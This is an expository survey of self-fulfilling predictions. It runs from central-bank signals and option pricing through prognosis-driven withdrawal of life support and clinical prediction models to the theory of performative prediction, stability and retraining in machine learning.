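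With private information, the result depends on how much people care about matching one another. Call that weight c, between 0 and 1, and again let α and β be the precision of the public and private signals. People give the public signal a weight of

α / (α + β(1 − c)),

whereas accuracy alone would justify only α / (α + β). Suppose that c is 0.75, the private signal has an error variance of 1 and the public signal has an error variance of 10. People should give the public signal a weight of about 9% but instead give it 29%. The average squared error of their actions is then 1.33, compared with 1 if the public signal did not exist.

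Many readers took this as a case against openness at central banks. Svensson (2005) replied, in a comment with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, that the model favours openness except in very special circumstances. The algebra supports him, because whatever the value of c, making the public signal slightly more precise can do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of the private signals. In the example above, if the public and private signals are equally accurate, the public signal cuts the average squared error from 1 to 0.68.

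In their answer, also called *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong credited Svensson with opening the debate on how large the effect is in practice. James and Lawler (2007) defended the original worry on different grounds in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*. They found that Morris and Shin's conclusions become considerably stronger when the central bank can also act on the economy directly through its policy. Svensson's argument succeeds against the original model, since the information of a central bank with a large staff is unlikely to be eight times noisier than a typical firm's. It is less clear that the argument succeeds when the bank can act on its information without publishing it.

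### Models and forecasters that markets believe

Economic theories can change markets as well. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguished three kinds of performativity, summarised in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026). Performativity is generic if people use a model, effective if using it changes their behaviour, and Barnesian if that change makes the world more like the model. Barnesian performativity is the closest to a self-fulfilling prediction.

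MacKenzie's main case, which he studied with Yuval Millo, is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options. A call option is the right to buy a share by a certain date at a fixed price, called the strike price. The formula calculates the option's value from the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, meaning how much its price tends to move. If traders believe the formula, they buy options priced below the value it gives and sell those priced above it, which pushes prices towards that value. De Unánue and Sobrino call this the canonical demonstration of a model that made itself true.

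The formula is easy to test because it assumes a single volatility for each share, so the prices of options with different strike prices should all imply the same volatility. A good fit doesn't prove that the formula caused it, because cheaper trading would also have brought prices closer to the formula, which assumes that trading is free. Since the stock market crash of October 1987, the implied volatilities have differed persistently. Options that pay out in a crash cost more than the formula implies, even though traders still use it. Its use therefore remains effective, but the Barnesian effect did not last.

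A single forecaster can have a similar influence if enough investors follow her. Suppose a famous investor says a company is undervalued. Her followers buy the shares, and the price rises as she predicted. But their buying does little to raise the company's profits, so if she overestimated them, the price will eventually fall.

A forecaster's warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose she warns that private equity funds will earn poor returns, and investors withdraw their money. The funds can then afford only their most promising purchases, so their average return rises and she looks mistaken. Investors who judge her by the outcome will trust her less, although her forecast might have been right if nobody had acted on it. Rational investors who saw this happen repeatedly would learn to allow for it, but warnings of rare disasters may be too infrequent for them to learn.

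## Self-fulfilling prognosis in medicine

A prognosis is a doctor's forecast of how an illness will turn out. It is often performative because doctors use it to decide on treatment. In intensive care, for example, they may withdraw life support from a patient they expect never to regain consciousness.

Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe a 62-year-old they call Hans, whose heart stops. Doctors restart it, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he stays in a coma. Tests over the next few days suggest severe brain damage, so his family and doctors agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. Mertens and King think this decision can be highly reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will ever find out.

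Suppose doctors forecast death for 100 patients like Hans, and 20 of them would have lived with full care. If care continued, the forecast would be right for 80 of them. If the doctors end care for all 100, everyone dies and the forecast is 100% accurate. If they end it for a randomly chosen half, 10 of the other 50 live and the forecast is 90% accurate. Accuracy rises with the number of patients whose care ends, although the doctors are no better at telling who could have lived.

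More careful forecasting doesn't solve the problem. A doctor might give each of 100 patients an 80% chance of dying, which is correct under full care. If her colleagues stop treatment because of that forecast, all 100 die and she looks too optimistic. A forecast of 100% would have been a fixed point, since her colleagues would also have stopped treatment and all 100 would have died.

The same process distorts research on prognostic tests. Researchers count a false positive when a patient with a bad test result recovers. If doctors see the bad result and end treatment, that patient can't recover, so a wrong prediction goes uncounted and the test looks more accurate than it is. Frota, Meza Comparan and colleagues (2025) call this self-fulfilling prophecy bias in *Do Neuroprognostic Studies in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors Report Factors*. It could affect a lot of data, since as many as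 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, according to *Burying our mistakes*.

### How many patients would have recovered?

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examines the records of 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest and were treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. Another 564 died of organ failure or a further cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them in the review because doctors may have held back some treatments. Three or four specialists, from a group of 38, discussed each of these 1,431 cases, then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

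In 64% of the cases, at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, which is a low threshold, and the median estimate was below 1%. At least one specialist gave a chance of 10% or more in 14% of cases, but all the reviewers did so in only 18 cases. The specialists knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in a field where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken prognoses, so their estimates may contain the bias that the researchers wanted to measure. Without knowing the outcomes, they did give good chances to 30 patients who had recovered, but those patients' doctors had kept treating them.

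Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, compared patients across countries instead. The researchers took 497 patients from two clinical trials whose life support had been withdrawn for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest, the wait European guidelines advise before making a prognosis. They matched these patients with others of similar age, medical circumstances and test results who had stayed on treatment in South Korea and some parts of Italy, where doctors rarely withdraw life support, and compared how many in each group could live independently after six months.

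The answer depended on how many bad signs a patient had, such as missing eye reflexes or a severely abnormal recording of brain activity (EEG). Under the guidelines, a poor outcome is likely if a patient has at least two, as 303 of the 497 patients did. The researchers found 202 matches for these patients, and none of the matches made a good recovery. Some survived with severe disability (15% of the Koreans and 25% of the Italians), so withdrawal affected how many patients died, but apparently not how many recovered well.

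Withdrawal did seem to matter for patients with fewer than two bad signs, whose prognosis is uncertain. Among all matched patients, 55 of 298 Koreans (18%) and 43 of 166 Italians (26%) recovered well, compared with at most one of the patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. The paper's abstract gives these percentages for uncertain cases alone, but the results section indicates that they cover everyone. If so, the rate among uncertain cases must be higher, since nobody with two or more bad signs recovered. The paper's weighted estimate is that up to 18% of the uncertain patients might have recovered well. The invented figure of 20 in 100 is therefore plausible for uncertain cases and far too high for patients with two or more bad signs.

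The comparison is limited because the researchers found Korean matches for only 60% of the patients and Italian matches for 33%, and they could match only on what hospitals had recorded. The trials also enrolled mostly people whose arrest had a cardiac cause, unlike the Korean and Italian studies. The estimate could also be too low. Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors who never withdraw treatment may still treat less intensively when they expect a bad outcome.

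Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment for at least four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later. None of the 16 patients with two or more bad signs in their last tests within 14 days had a good outcome. With so few patients, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 20%, whereas the 202 matches in the Korean and Italian data suggest a rate below 2%. Among the patients who recovered, the first EEG in that period had wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 10%, while the last EEG had done so for none.

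Goetze's team excluded patients whose doctors withdrew treatment early, which could have removed the patients whose prognosis had been self-fulfilling. The team checked 39 of the excluded patients and found that their test results were as bad as, or worse than, those of patients who did poorly under continued care. This suggests that withdrawing treatment prevented few recoveries in these hospitals. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings* describes similar evidence from patients whom doctors kept treating despite poor signs, none of whom unexpectedly recovered later.

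The remaining danger is ending treatment too early or on weak evidence. *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* (2026) identified "late awakeners", about 13% of its patients, who were in a deep coma for the first 48 hours and improved only after 72 hours. They made up a third of the patients who did well. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* (2026) suggests that lingering sedatives explain part of the delay. Yet *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found in hospital records that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients with an uncertain prognosis.

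The evidence on bleeding in the brain is weaker. The decision in these cases is often a do-not-resuscitate order, which formally tells staff only not to attempt resuscitation if the heart or breathing stops. *Mechanical Ventilation for Comatose Patients with Inoperative Acute Intracerebral Hemorrhage* reports that an early order tends to make care less aggressive overall, but that patients with these orders did not do badly when their other care was good. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* that survival at their centre improved markedly after it introduced a package of early treatments, and that a fall in orders during the first 24 hours accounted for the improvement.

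*Early do-not-resuscitate orders in intracerebral haemorrhage* (Brizzi, Abul-Kasim and colleagues, 2012) reports that North American studies had already linked early do-not-resuscitate orders to higher mortality. But doctors write these orders more often for sicker patients, so this link doesn't show how many of the patients who died would have recovered without one.

### A model can harm patients and still rank them well

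*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that statistical models that predict patients' outcomes can cause the same problem. Hospitals usually judge such models by calibration, how closely forecasts match observed frequencies, and by discrimination, how well the model separates patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

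Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. With invented numbers, and 100 patients of each kind:

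| Tumour | Forecast survival | Survival when all had radiotherapy | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Using the model has led to 20 more deaths, but its AUC has risen. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with fast-growing ones. Before the change, both shares were 60%, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, so the AUC is 0.71. The hospital stopped giving an effective treatment to the patients who were already doing worse, which widened the gap in survival between the groups and made survivors easier to tell apart from those who died.

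The general result assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, that it now treats only patients whose forecast is above some threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The model uses one feature with two values, like the tumour's growth rate. Van Amsterdam's team call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This differs from Merton's sense, since the forecast of 40% in the example became less accurate. They prove two things:

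- If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, or leaves it unchanged, the AUC can't fall.
- The new policy harms a group if it withholds a treatment that helped that group, or introduces one that hurts it.

Withholding an effective treatment from patients with a poor outlook meets both conditions. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past data, so validating it more thoroughly before deployment offers no protection. In the simulations, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, and this could happen even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

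A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on whom the hospital treated before:

| New policy | Policy before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

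Calibration gives more information. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have caught the change, because the model forecast 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam's team prove that if a model was calibrated on the old data, it stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The proof is short:

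1. The two groups have different forecasts, so calibration on the old data means that each forecast equals that group's old outcome rate.
2. Calibration after deployment means that each forecast also equals the group's new outcome rate, so the two rates are equal.
3. The difference between the rates is the change in treatment (1 if the group gained it, −1 if it lost it, 0 if neither) multiplied by the treatment's effect on the group.
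4. That product is zero only if one of the two factors is zero.

They conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion is too strong because it ignores every outcome except the predicted one. If the hospital had stopped radiotherapy for the slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects. Ending life support for patients who would have died anyway also leaves the forecast of death correct, and it may spare their families a long ordeal.

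The proof also relies on there being only two groups. If patients who respond differently share a forecast, a new policy could help some and harm as many others, and the model would still look calibrated. Unchanged calibration then shows only that the average outcome stayed the same among patients with the same forecast.

### When a good warning looks like a mistake

A useful model can also look worse after deployment if doctors prevent the events it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk, and that doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which halve the risk. Only 20 patients then develop dangerously low blood pressure, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk twofold.

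The model's AUC would probably fall too, because the high-risk patients' outcomes are now closer to those of the other patients. Van Amsterdam's team call such a model beneficial and self-defeating, and warn that a hospital might withdraw it because its measured performance is poor.

Updating the model can be worse than withdrawing it. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* lists recalibration, which adjusts a model's forecasts to fit recent outcomes, among the commonly recommended updating methods. Recalibrating the sepsis model would lower its forecast for these patients from 40% to 20%. If doctors act only on risks above 30%, they would stop giving the early treatment, and the number of patients who have the event would return to 40. The next update would restore the warning and the treatment. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring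 and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this danger "updating away useful signals".

If the hospital updates the radiotherapy model on the new data, the model will forecast 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. That forecast is correct under the new policy and seems to justify it, and later updates would leave it unchanged. After one update, the harmful model has better discrimination and perfect calibration, whereas the helpful sepsis model switches back and forth. In both cases, the new data reflect treatment that the model itself brought about. The theory of repeated retraining covers when such updates stop changing the model.

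### Remedies

Researchers who validate a prognostic test can hide its results from the doctors who treat the patients. This stops the test from causing the deaths it predicts, but doctors who can't see a blood test may still end treatment because of an EEG. Patients who do badly on one tend to do badly on the other, so deaths that followed from the EEG result can make the blood test look more accurate than it is. Hiding results is also often impractical. Goetze's team could not do it, because the tests were part of routine care and families and doctors were entitled to the results.

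Delaying the withdrawal of treatment gives patients who wake late time to recover. Under the trial protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, doctors may not withdraw treatment because of a presumed poor outcome until the formal prognosis at 72 hours. The physician who makes that prognosis doesn't know which trial treatment the patient received and gives no advice on withdrawal.

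Forecasters can also state which treatment they are assuming. "The chance that Hans will wake if full life support continues for four weeks" stays the same whatever his doctors decide. If they withdraw treatment and he dies, his death leaves the forecast untested. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that a model whose developers ignored later treatment predicts risk under whatever treatment past patients got. When doctors use the model to decide on treatment, they change the treatment patients get, which makes the forecast invalid.

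Researchers estimating such forecasts have to avoid counting withdrawal of treatment as proof that a patient would not have recovered. *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) compared two approaches using data on 1,254 patients. One counts patients who died after withdrawal as having failed to wake. The other, called censoring, uses their data only up to the withdrawal and leaves what would have happened afterwards as unknown. The first approach gave systematically more pessimistic forecasts for patients whose doctors were more likely to withdraw treatment.

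Suppose that doctors withdraw treatment from 40 of 100 patients before anyone has woken, and 15 of the other 60 later wake. Counting the 40 as patients who would never have woken gives a 15% chance of waking, and censoring them gives 25%. The second figure is right only if the 40 were no sicker than the 60, apart from differences the model adjusts for. If doctors withdrew treatment from the patients least likely to wake, 25% is too high. If a hospital always ends treatment after a certain test result, its records can't show whether those patients would have woken with continued treatment, which is why the Korean and Italian data are valuable.

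Even a good forecast under a stated treatment may not help patients, since doctors may misread or ignore it. To find out whether it does, van Amsterdam's team recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which care-givers have access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes. They randomise care-givers instead of patients because a doctor who has seen the model's forecasts for some patients may think differently about the rest. The results apply to a particular model used in a particular way, so a major update may require another trial. Scales, Golan and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Appropriate Neurologic Prognostication after Cardiac Arrest*, used a related design, the stepped-wedge trial, in which groups adopt a change at different, randomly assigned times. They aimed to improve how doctors make a prognosis, not to evaluate a model.

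Monitoring is cheaper, but it is useful only if hospitals track the right things. Van Amsterdam's team found that guidance from American and European medicines regulators focused mainly on predictive performance, which improved in the radiotherapy example even though using the model harmed patients. They recommend tracking changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes instead. Even then, comparing outcomes before and after deployment can mislead if other treatments changed over the same period. Many hospitals may not yet have planned any of this. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), a review of models already in clinical use, found signs that many had no updating strategy.

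## Performative stability and performative optimality in machine learning

When a hospital updates a prediction model on recent records, the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one, as happened with the radiotherapy and sepsis models. *Performative Prediction*, which first appeared in 2020, gives a general theory of this situation. Perdomo and colleagues start from the usual goal of machine learning, finding the model with the lowest average loss, which measures how bad its predictions are. Ordinary theory averages the loss over a fixed distribution of data, but their theory lets the distribution depend on the model.

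### The distribution map

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data that result from deploying that model. One item of data, z, is typically a person's features together with her outcome. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on z, its performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

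PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and affects the data that test them. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ_PS produces:

θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, where z comes from D(θ_PS).

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

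θ_PO minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, where z comes from D(θ).

The data stay fixed as θ varies in the first formula but change with θ in the second. A bank can check whether its current model is stable using only data collected under that model, by fitting a new model to those data and seeing whether it gets the same one back. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that would result from deploying it.

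Suppose the loss is squared error, a model can give each person any forecast, and each person's outcome depends only on their own forecast. Then a stable model's forecast for each person is a fixed point. A less flexible model can be stable but wrong about individuals. If a bank has to give all applicants the same forecast, a stable forecast equals the average default rate that results from announcing it.

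### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature x, which is either 1 or −1, and the chance of heads is

1/2 + μx + εθx.

The model forecasts 1/2 + θx, so θ sets how far the forecast departs from 50%. The number μ is the influence of x itself, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2 and x = 1, the two models compare like this:

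| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of heads | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual chance of heads | 75% | 76.7% |
| Loss from the coin's randomness | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Loss from the wrong forecast | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Total loss | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model, although its forecast is wrong. If the forecast is p and the actual chance of heads is q, the average squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term measures how unpredictable the coin is, and it shrinks as q moves away from 50%. Raising the forecast above 75% by a small amount h makes heads more likely, which cuts the first term by about 0.1h. It also puts the forecast 0.8h above the actual chance, which adds 0.64h² to the loss. When h is small, h² is much smaller than h, so a slight exaggeration lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when h is about 8.3 percentage points.

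If the forecast is self-defeating, the optimal model understates the probability of heads. With ε = −0.2, the stable forecast is 66.7% and the optimal one is 64.3%. The lower forecast raises the probability of heads from 66.7% to 67.1%, which makes the outcome slightly easier to predict.

The stable and optimal models can also coincide. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, give the example of a service that forecasts how long a trip will take. To use invented numbers, suppose the trip takes 30 minutes on dry days and 12 minutes longer in the rain, and that each minute the service adds to its forecast above 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. On a rainy day, a forecast of 38 minutes is correct, because the 8 added minutes shorten the 42-minute trip by 4. The travel time has no randomness for the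 service to reduce, so the stable model is also optimal.

A performatively optimal forecast has the lowest loss, but it can be worse for the person it is about. Suppose a loan applicant would default with probability 40% at the ordinary interest rate and 90% at a high one, which the bank charges if its forecast is above 50%. Forecasts of 40% and 90% are both stable, with expected squared errors of 0.24 and 0.09. The 90% forecast is optimal because near-certain default is easier to predict, even though it makes her more likely to default.

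### Repeated retraining

Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

θ_(t+1) minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, where z comes from D(θ_t).

Retraining leaves a model unchanged exactly when the model is stable. In the coin example, each new θ is 0.2 plus 0.2 times the old one. If the first model is trained on data that no forecast has influenced, its forecast for x = 1 is 70%, and retraining moves it to 74%, 74.8% and so on towards 75%. If the owner starts with the optimal forecast of 83.3%, retraining gives 76.7%, then 75.3%, and again approaches 75%.

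Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three quantities are in the right proportion. The first is the sensitivity of the distribution map. A map is ε-sensitive if

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for any two models. Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, which treats a distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. The second quantity, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes. The third, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as a function of θ. If γ is above zero, the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. The argument then runs:

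1. Two models that differ by a distance s produce data that differ by at most εs.
2. That difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεs.
3. The slope rises by at least γ for every unit that θ moves, so the minimum of the average loss moves by at most βεs/γ.

Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees a single stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to the stable model by a factor of at least 1,000. With ρ = 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

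Retraining can fail when any one of these conditions does not hold. If ρ is 1 or more, each correction can overshoot by at least as much as the last, as it did for the pollster whose voters reacted by 1.5 points to every point in the forecast. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can fail even when the model has only a tiny influence on outcomes. In an example with the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ, the stable model is 0. But the loss is lowest at θ = −1 when y is positive and at θ = 1 when y is negative, so retraining from any other starting point jumps between −1 and 1 forever.

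A discontinuous distribution map isn't ε-sensitive for any ε, and it may have no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 1 when θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, and the loss is squared error. Retraining then alternates between θ = 0 and θ = 1, and the prediction is wrong every time. The sepsis model had the same problem, switching its warning on and off with each update.

Owners must also decide how often to deploy a new model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study learners that adjust the model slightly after each new case, and either deploy every adjustment or collect more cases between deployments. Both methods converge under conditions like those above. In experiments, deploying every adjustment generally worked better when the model's influence on the data was weak, and waiting worked better when it was strong.

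### When the stable model is the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the coin example, if θ can't exceed 0.5 (a forecast of 100%), L is 1 and the bound is 0.2, while the actual distance is about 0.083. They concluded that when retraining converges, the resulting model has nearly the lowest performative risk.

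This is reassuring only if the bound is small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that L is often so large that the bound rules out nothing, and that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk. In the paper's example, the data are a single value z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ is between −1 and 1, the risk is −0.25θ², which is lowest at −1 and 1 and highest at the stable model, 0.

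For example, suppose retraining starts from θ = 1, where the data are z = 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. On those data, θ = 0.75 would have a loss of about −0.28, so retraining chooses it. Deploying it lowers z to about 0.56, and the loss rises to about −0.14. Each round of retraining lowers the loss on the existing data but leads to a higher loss after deployment, as θ approaches 0.

That loss rewards large outcomes as well as accuracy, but the coin gives the same result with ordinary squared error if the forecast is influential enough. Let μ = 0 and ε = 0.75. The stable forecast is 50%, and its loss of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 100% when x = 1 makes heads come up 87.5% of the time and has a loss of 0.125. Retraining would lower that forecast to 87.5%, then to about 78%, and eventually to 50%.

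In both cases, the problem can arise once ε exceeds γ/(2β), half the limit below which retraining converges. Miller and colleagues prove that below this lower limit the performative risk is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, provided the data satisfy a condition called mixture dominance. This means that the data from a model halfway between two others cause no more loss than an even mixture of the data from those two, and likewise for other proportions. Between the two limits, retraining converges to a single model, but that model may have the highest performative risk of all.

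The performative risk can also be convex no matter how strongly predictions influence outcomes. Miller and colleagues describe forecasts of an election margin, where predicting a large margin discourages people from voting. If the forecast is linear in θ and shifts the margin by an amount proportional to θ, the error is also linear in θ, so the squared error is convex.

### Finding an optimal model

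Changing θ affects the performative risk by changing both the loss on the existing data and the data itself. In the first coin example, the slope of the risk is the sum of 1.6θ − 0.4, from the first effect, and −0.4θ, from the second. At the stable model, θ = 0.25, the first part is zero and the second is −0.1, so a slightly larger θ would have a lower risk. Retraining misses this improvement because it ignores the second part. Every method for finding optimal models needs some information about the second effect.

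Performative gradient methods use how the data changed between deployments to estimate the second part of the slope, which comes from the model's effect on the data. They then move θ down the combined slope. Derivative-free methods deploy slightly different models and move towards the ones with lower losses, without separating the two parts. Miller and colleagues note that derivative-free methods reach the optimum when the performative risk is convex, but usually slowly.

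One approach to finding the performative optimum is to learn the distribution map first. In the coin example, a forecaster could deploy θ = 0 and θ = 0.4 and find that heads come up 70% and 78% of the time when x = 1. If she assumes that the response is linear, she can infer that ε is 0.2 and calculate that the optimal θ is one third. This needs far less data than searching for the optimum without a model of the response, but if the response isn't linear, she will calculate the optimum for the wrong map.

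Other work aims to keep losses low during the search for an optimal model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists bandit methods among the approaches to optimality. A learner's regret is her total extra loss compared with deploying the best model from the start. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* credits Jagadeesan and colleagues with observing that she gets more information than in a standard bandit problem, because she sees the data as well as her loss. Suppose the current model has a loss of 0.20 and another model would have a loss of 0.30 on the same data. If the map's sensitivity implies that deploying the other model could lower its loss by at most 0.05, its performative risk is at least 0.25, so she can rule it out without deploying it.

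All these methods learn how people respond by exposing them to models that may be worse than the current one. That may be acceptable for travel-time forecasts, but it is harder to justify when forecasts determine who keeps receiving intensive care.

### A simulation with credit data

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They took 18,357 records from a public data set, about 45% of them from people who had defaulted, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to ten features. Applicants could change three of these: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. The penalty for changing a feature grew with the size of the change, so each applicant shifted it by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk.

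Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small but never converged when it was large. The theory guaranteed convergence only at ε = 0.01. A version that took a single small step each round also converged for small ε, although no value of ε in the experiment met the condition for its guarantee of convergence. The conditions therefore seem stricter than necessary for data like these. In a variant with two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one when ε was small.

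The simulation is weak evidence about real lending because the researchers chose how the applicants would react. The simulated applicants gamed the model, but this never changed whether they defaulted, so the simulation leaves out the self-fulfilling effect of a high interest rate.

### Stability by mixing models

For several years, nearly all guarantees of stability required the data to respond weakly and smoothly to the model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) object that this condition fails whenever someone acts on a threshold, such as when schools help pupils whose forecast falls below a cutoff. Even when the data respond smoothly, a stable model can be hard to find. One exists if the map is ε-sensitive for any finite ε, the loss is convex and the parameters are bounded. But Anagnostides and colleagues have proved that finding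 one can be PPAD-hard when ρ is above 1, meaning as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. In the example where the outcome jumps at one half, a forecaster who announces 0.499 half the time and 0.5 the other half sees each outcome equally often. Her average loss is about 0.25, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on those data.

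They prove that any "no-regret" learner produces a stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. In the long run, such a learner's average loss is no higher than that of the best single model, judged on the data that actually appeared. (This is a weaker standard than the regret above, which judges the other model on the data it would have produced.) Choosing uniformly at random among all the models the learner has deployed gives the stable mixture. In the same example, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 if the model is retrained on only the latest data. If it is retrained on all the data so far, the forecast is the average of all past outcomes and moves towards one half.

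The drawback of this approach is the number of models that the owner must deploy, which grows as a power of the accuracy required. A follow-up, Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), gives a method for which the number grows only as the number of parameters, d, times the logarithm of the accuracy. Their example is a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Ignoring constants, a model with ten parameters would need about 70 deployments to come within 0.001 of stability. They also prove that no method can do much better at high accuracy, so the approach suits small models but not those with millions of parameters.

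If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the owner's mixture gives a single model that is itself stable. This includes the case ρ = 1, for which nobody had previously shown how to find a stable model from a finite amount of data. If ρ is greater than 1, the owner may have to keep randomising between models, so two identical patients could receive different forecasts.

Mixing models also does nothing to make them useful. Perdomo's coin-tossing forecaster, whose forecasts were calibrated but uninformative, was using an approximately stable mixture.

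Other recent work examines retraining on incomplete or distorted data. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on these observed cases can lead away from the stable model. They suggest assuming the worst within a plausible range for the missing outcomes, which keeps the resulting model within a known distance of the stable one. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies forecasts that give a range instead of a single value. It finds that the same constant determines whether retraining converges and whether such ranges can have valid guarantees.

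### Learning from a sample that reacts

Most of this theory concerns a population that reacts to a model and then supplies the data for the next one. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a model that learns from a sample before it is used on the whole population. For example, a navigation service might test its forecasts on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. The drivers in the test react to the forecasts, and the other drivers will react later, perhaps differently.

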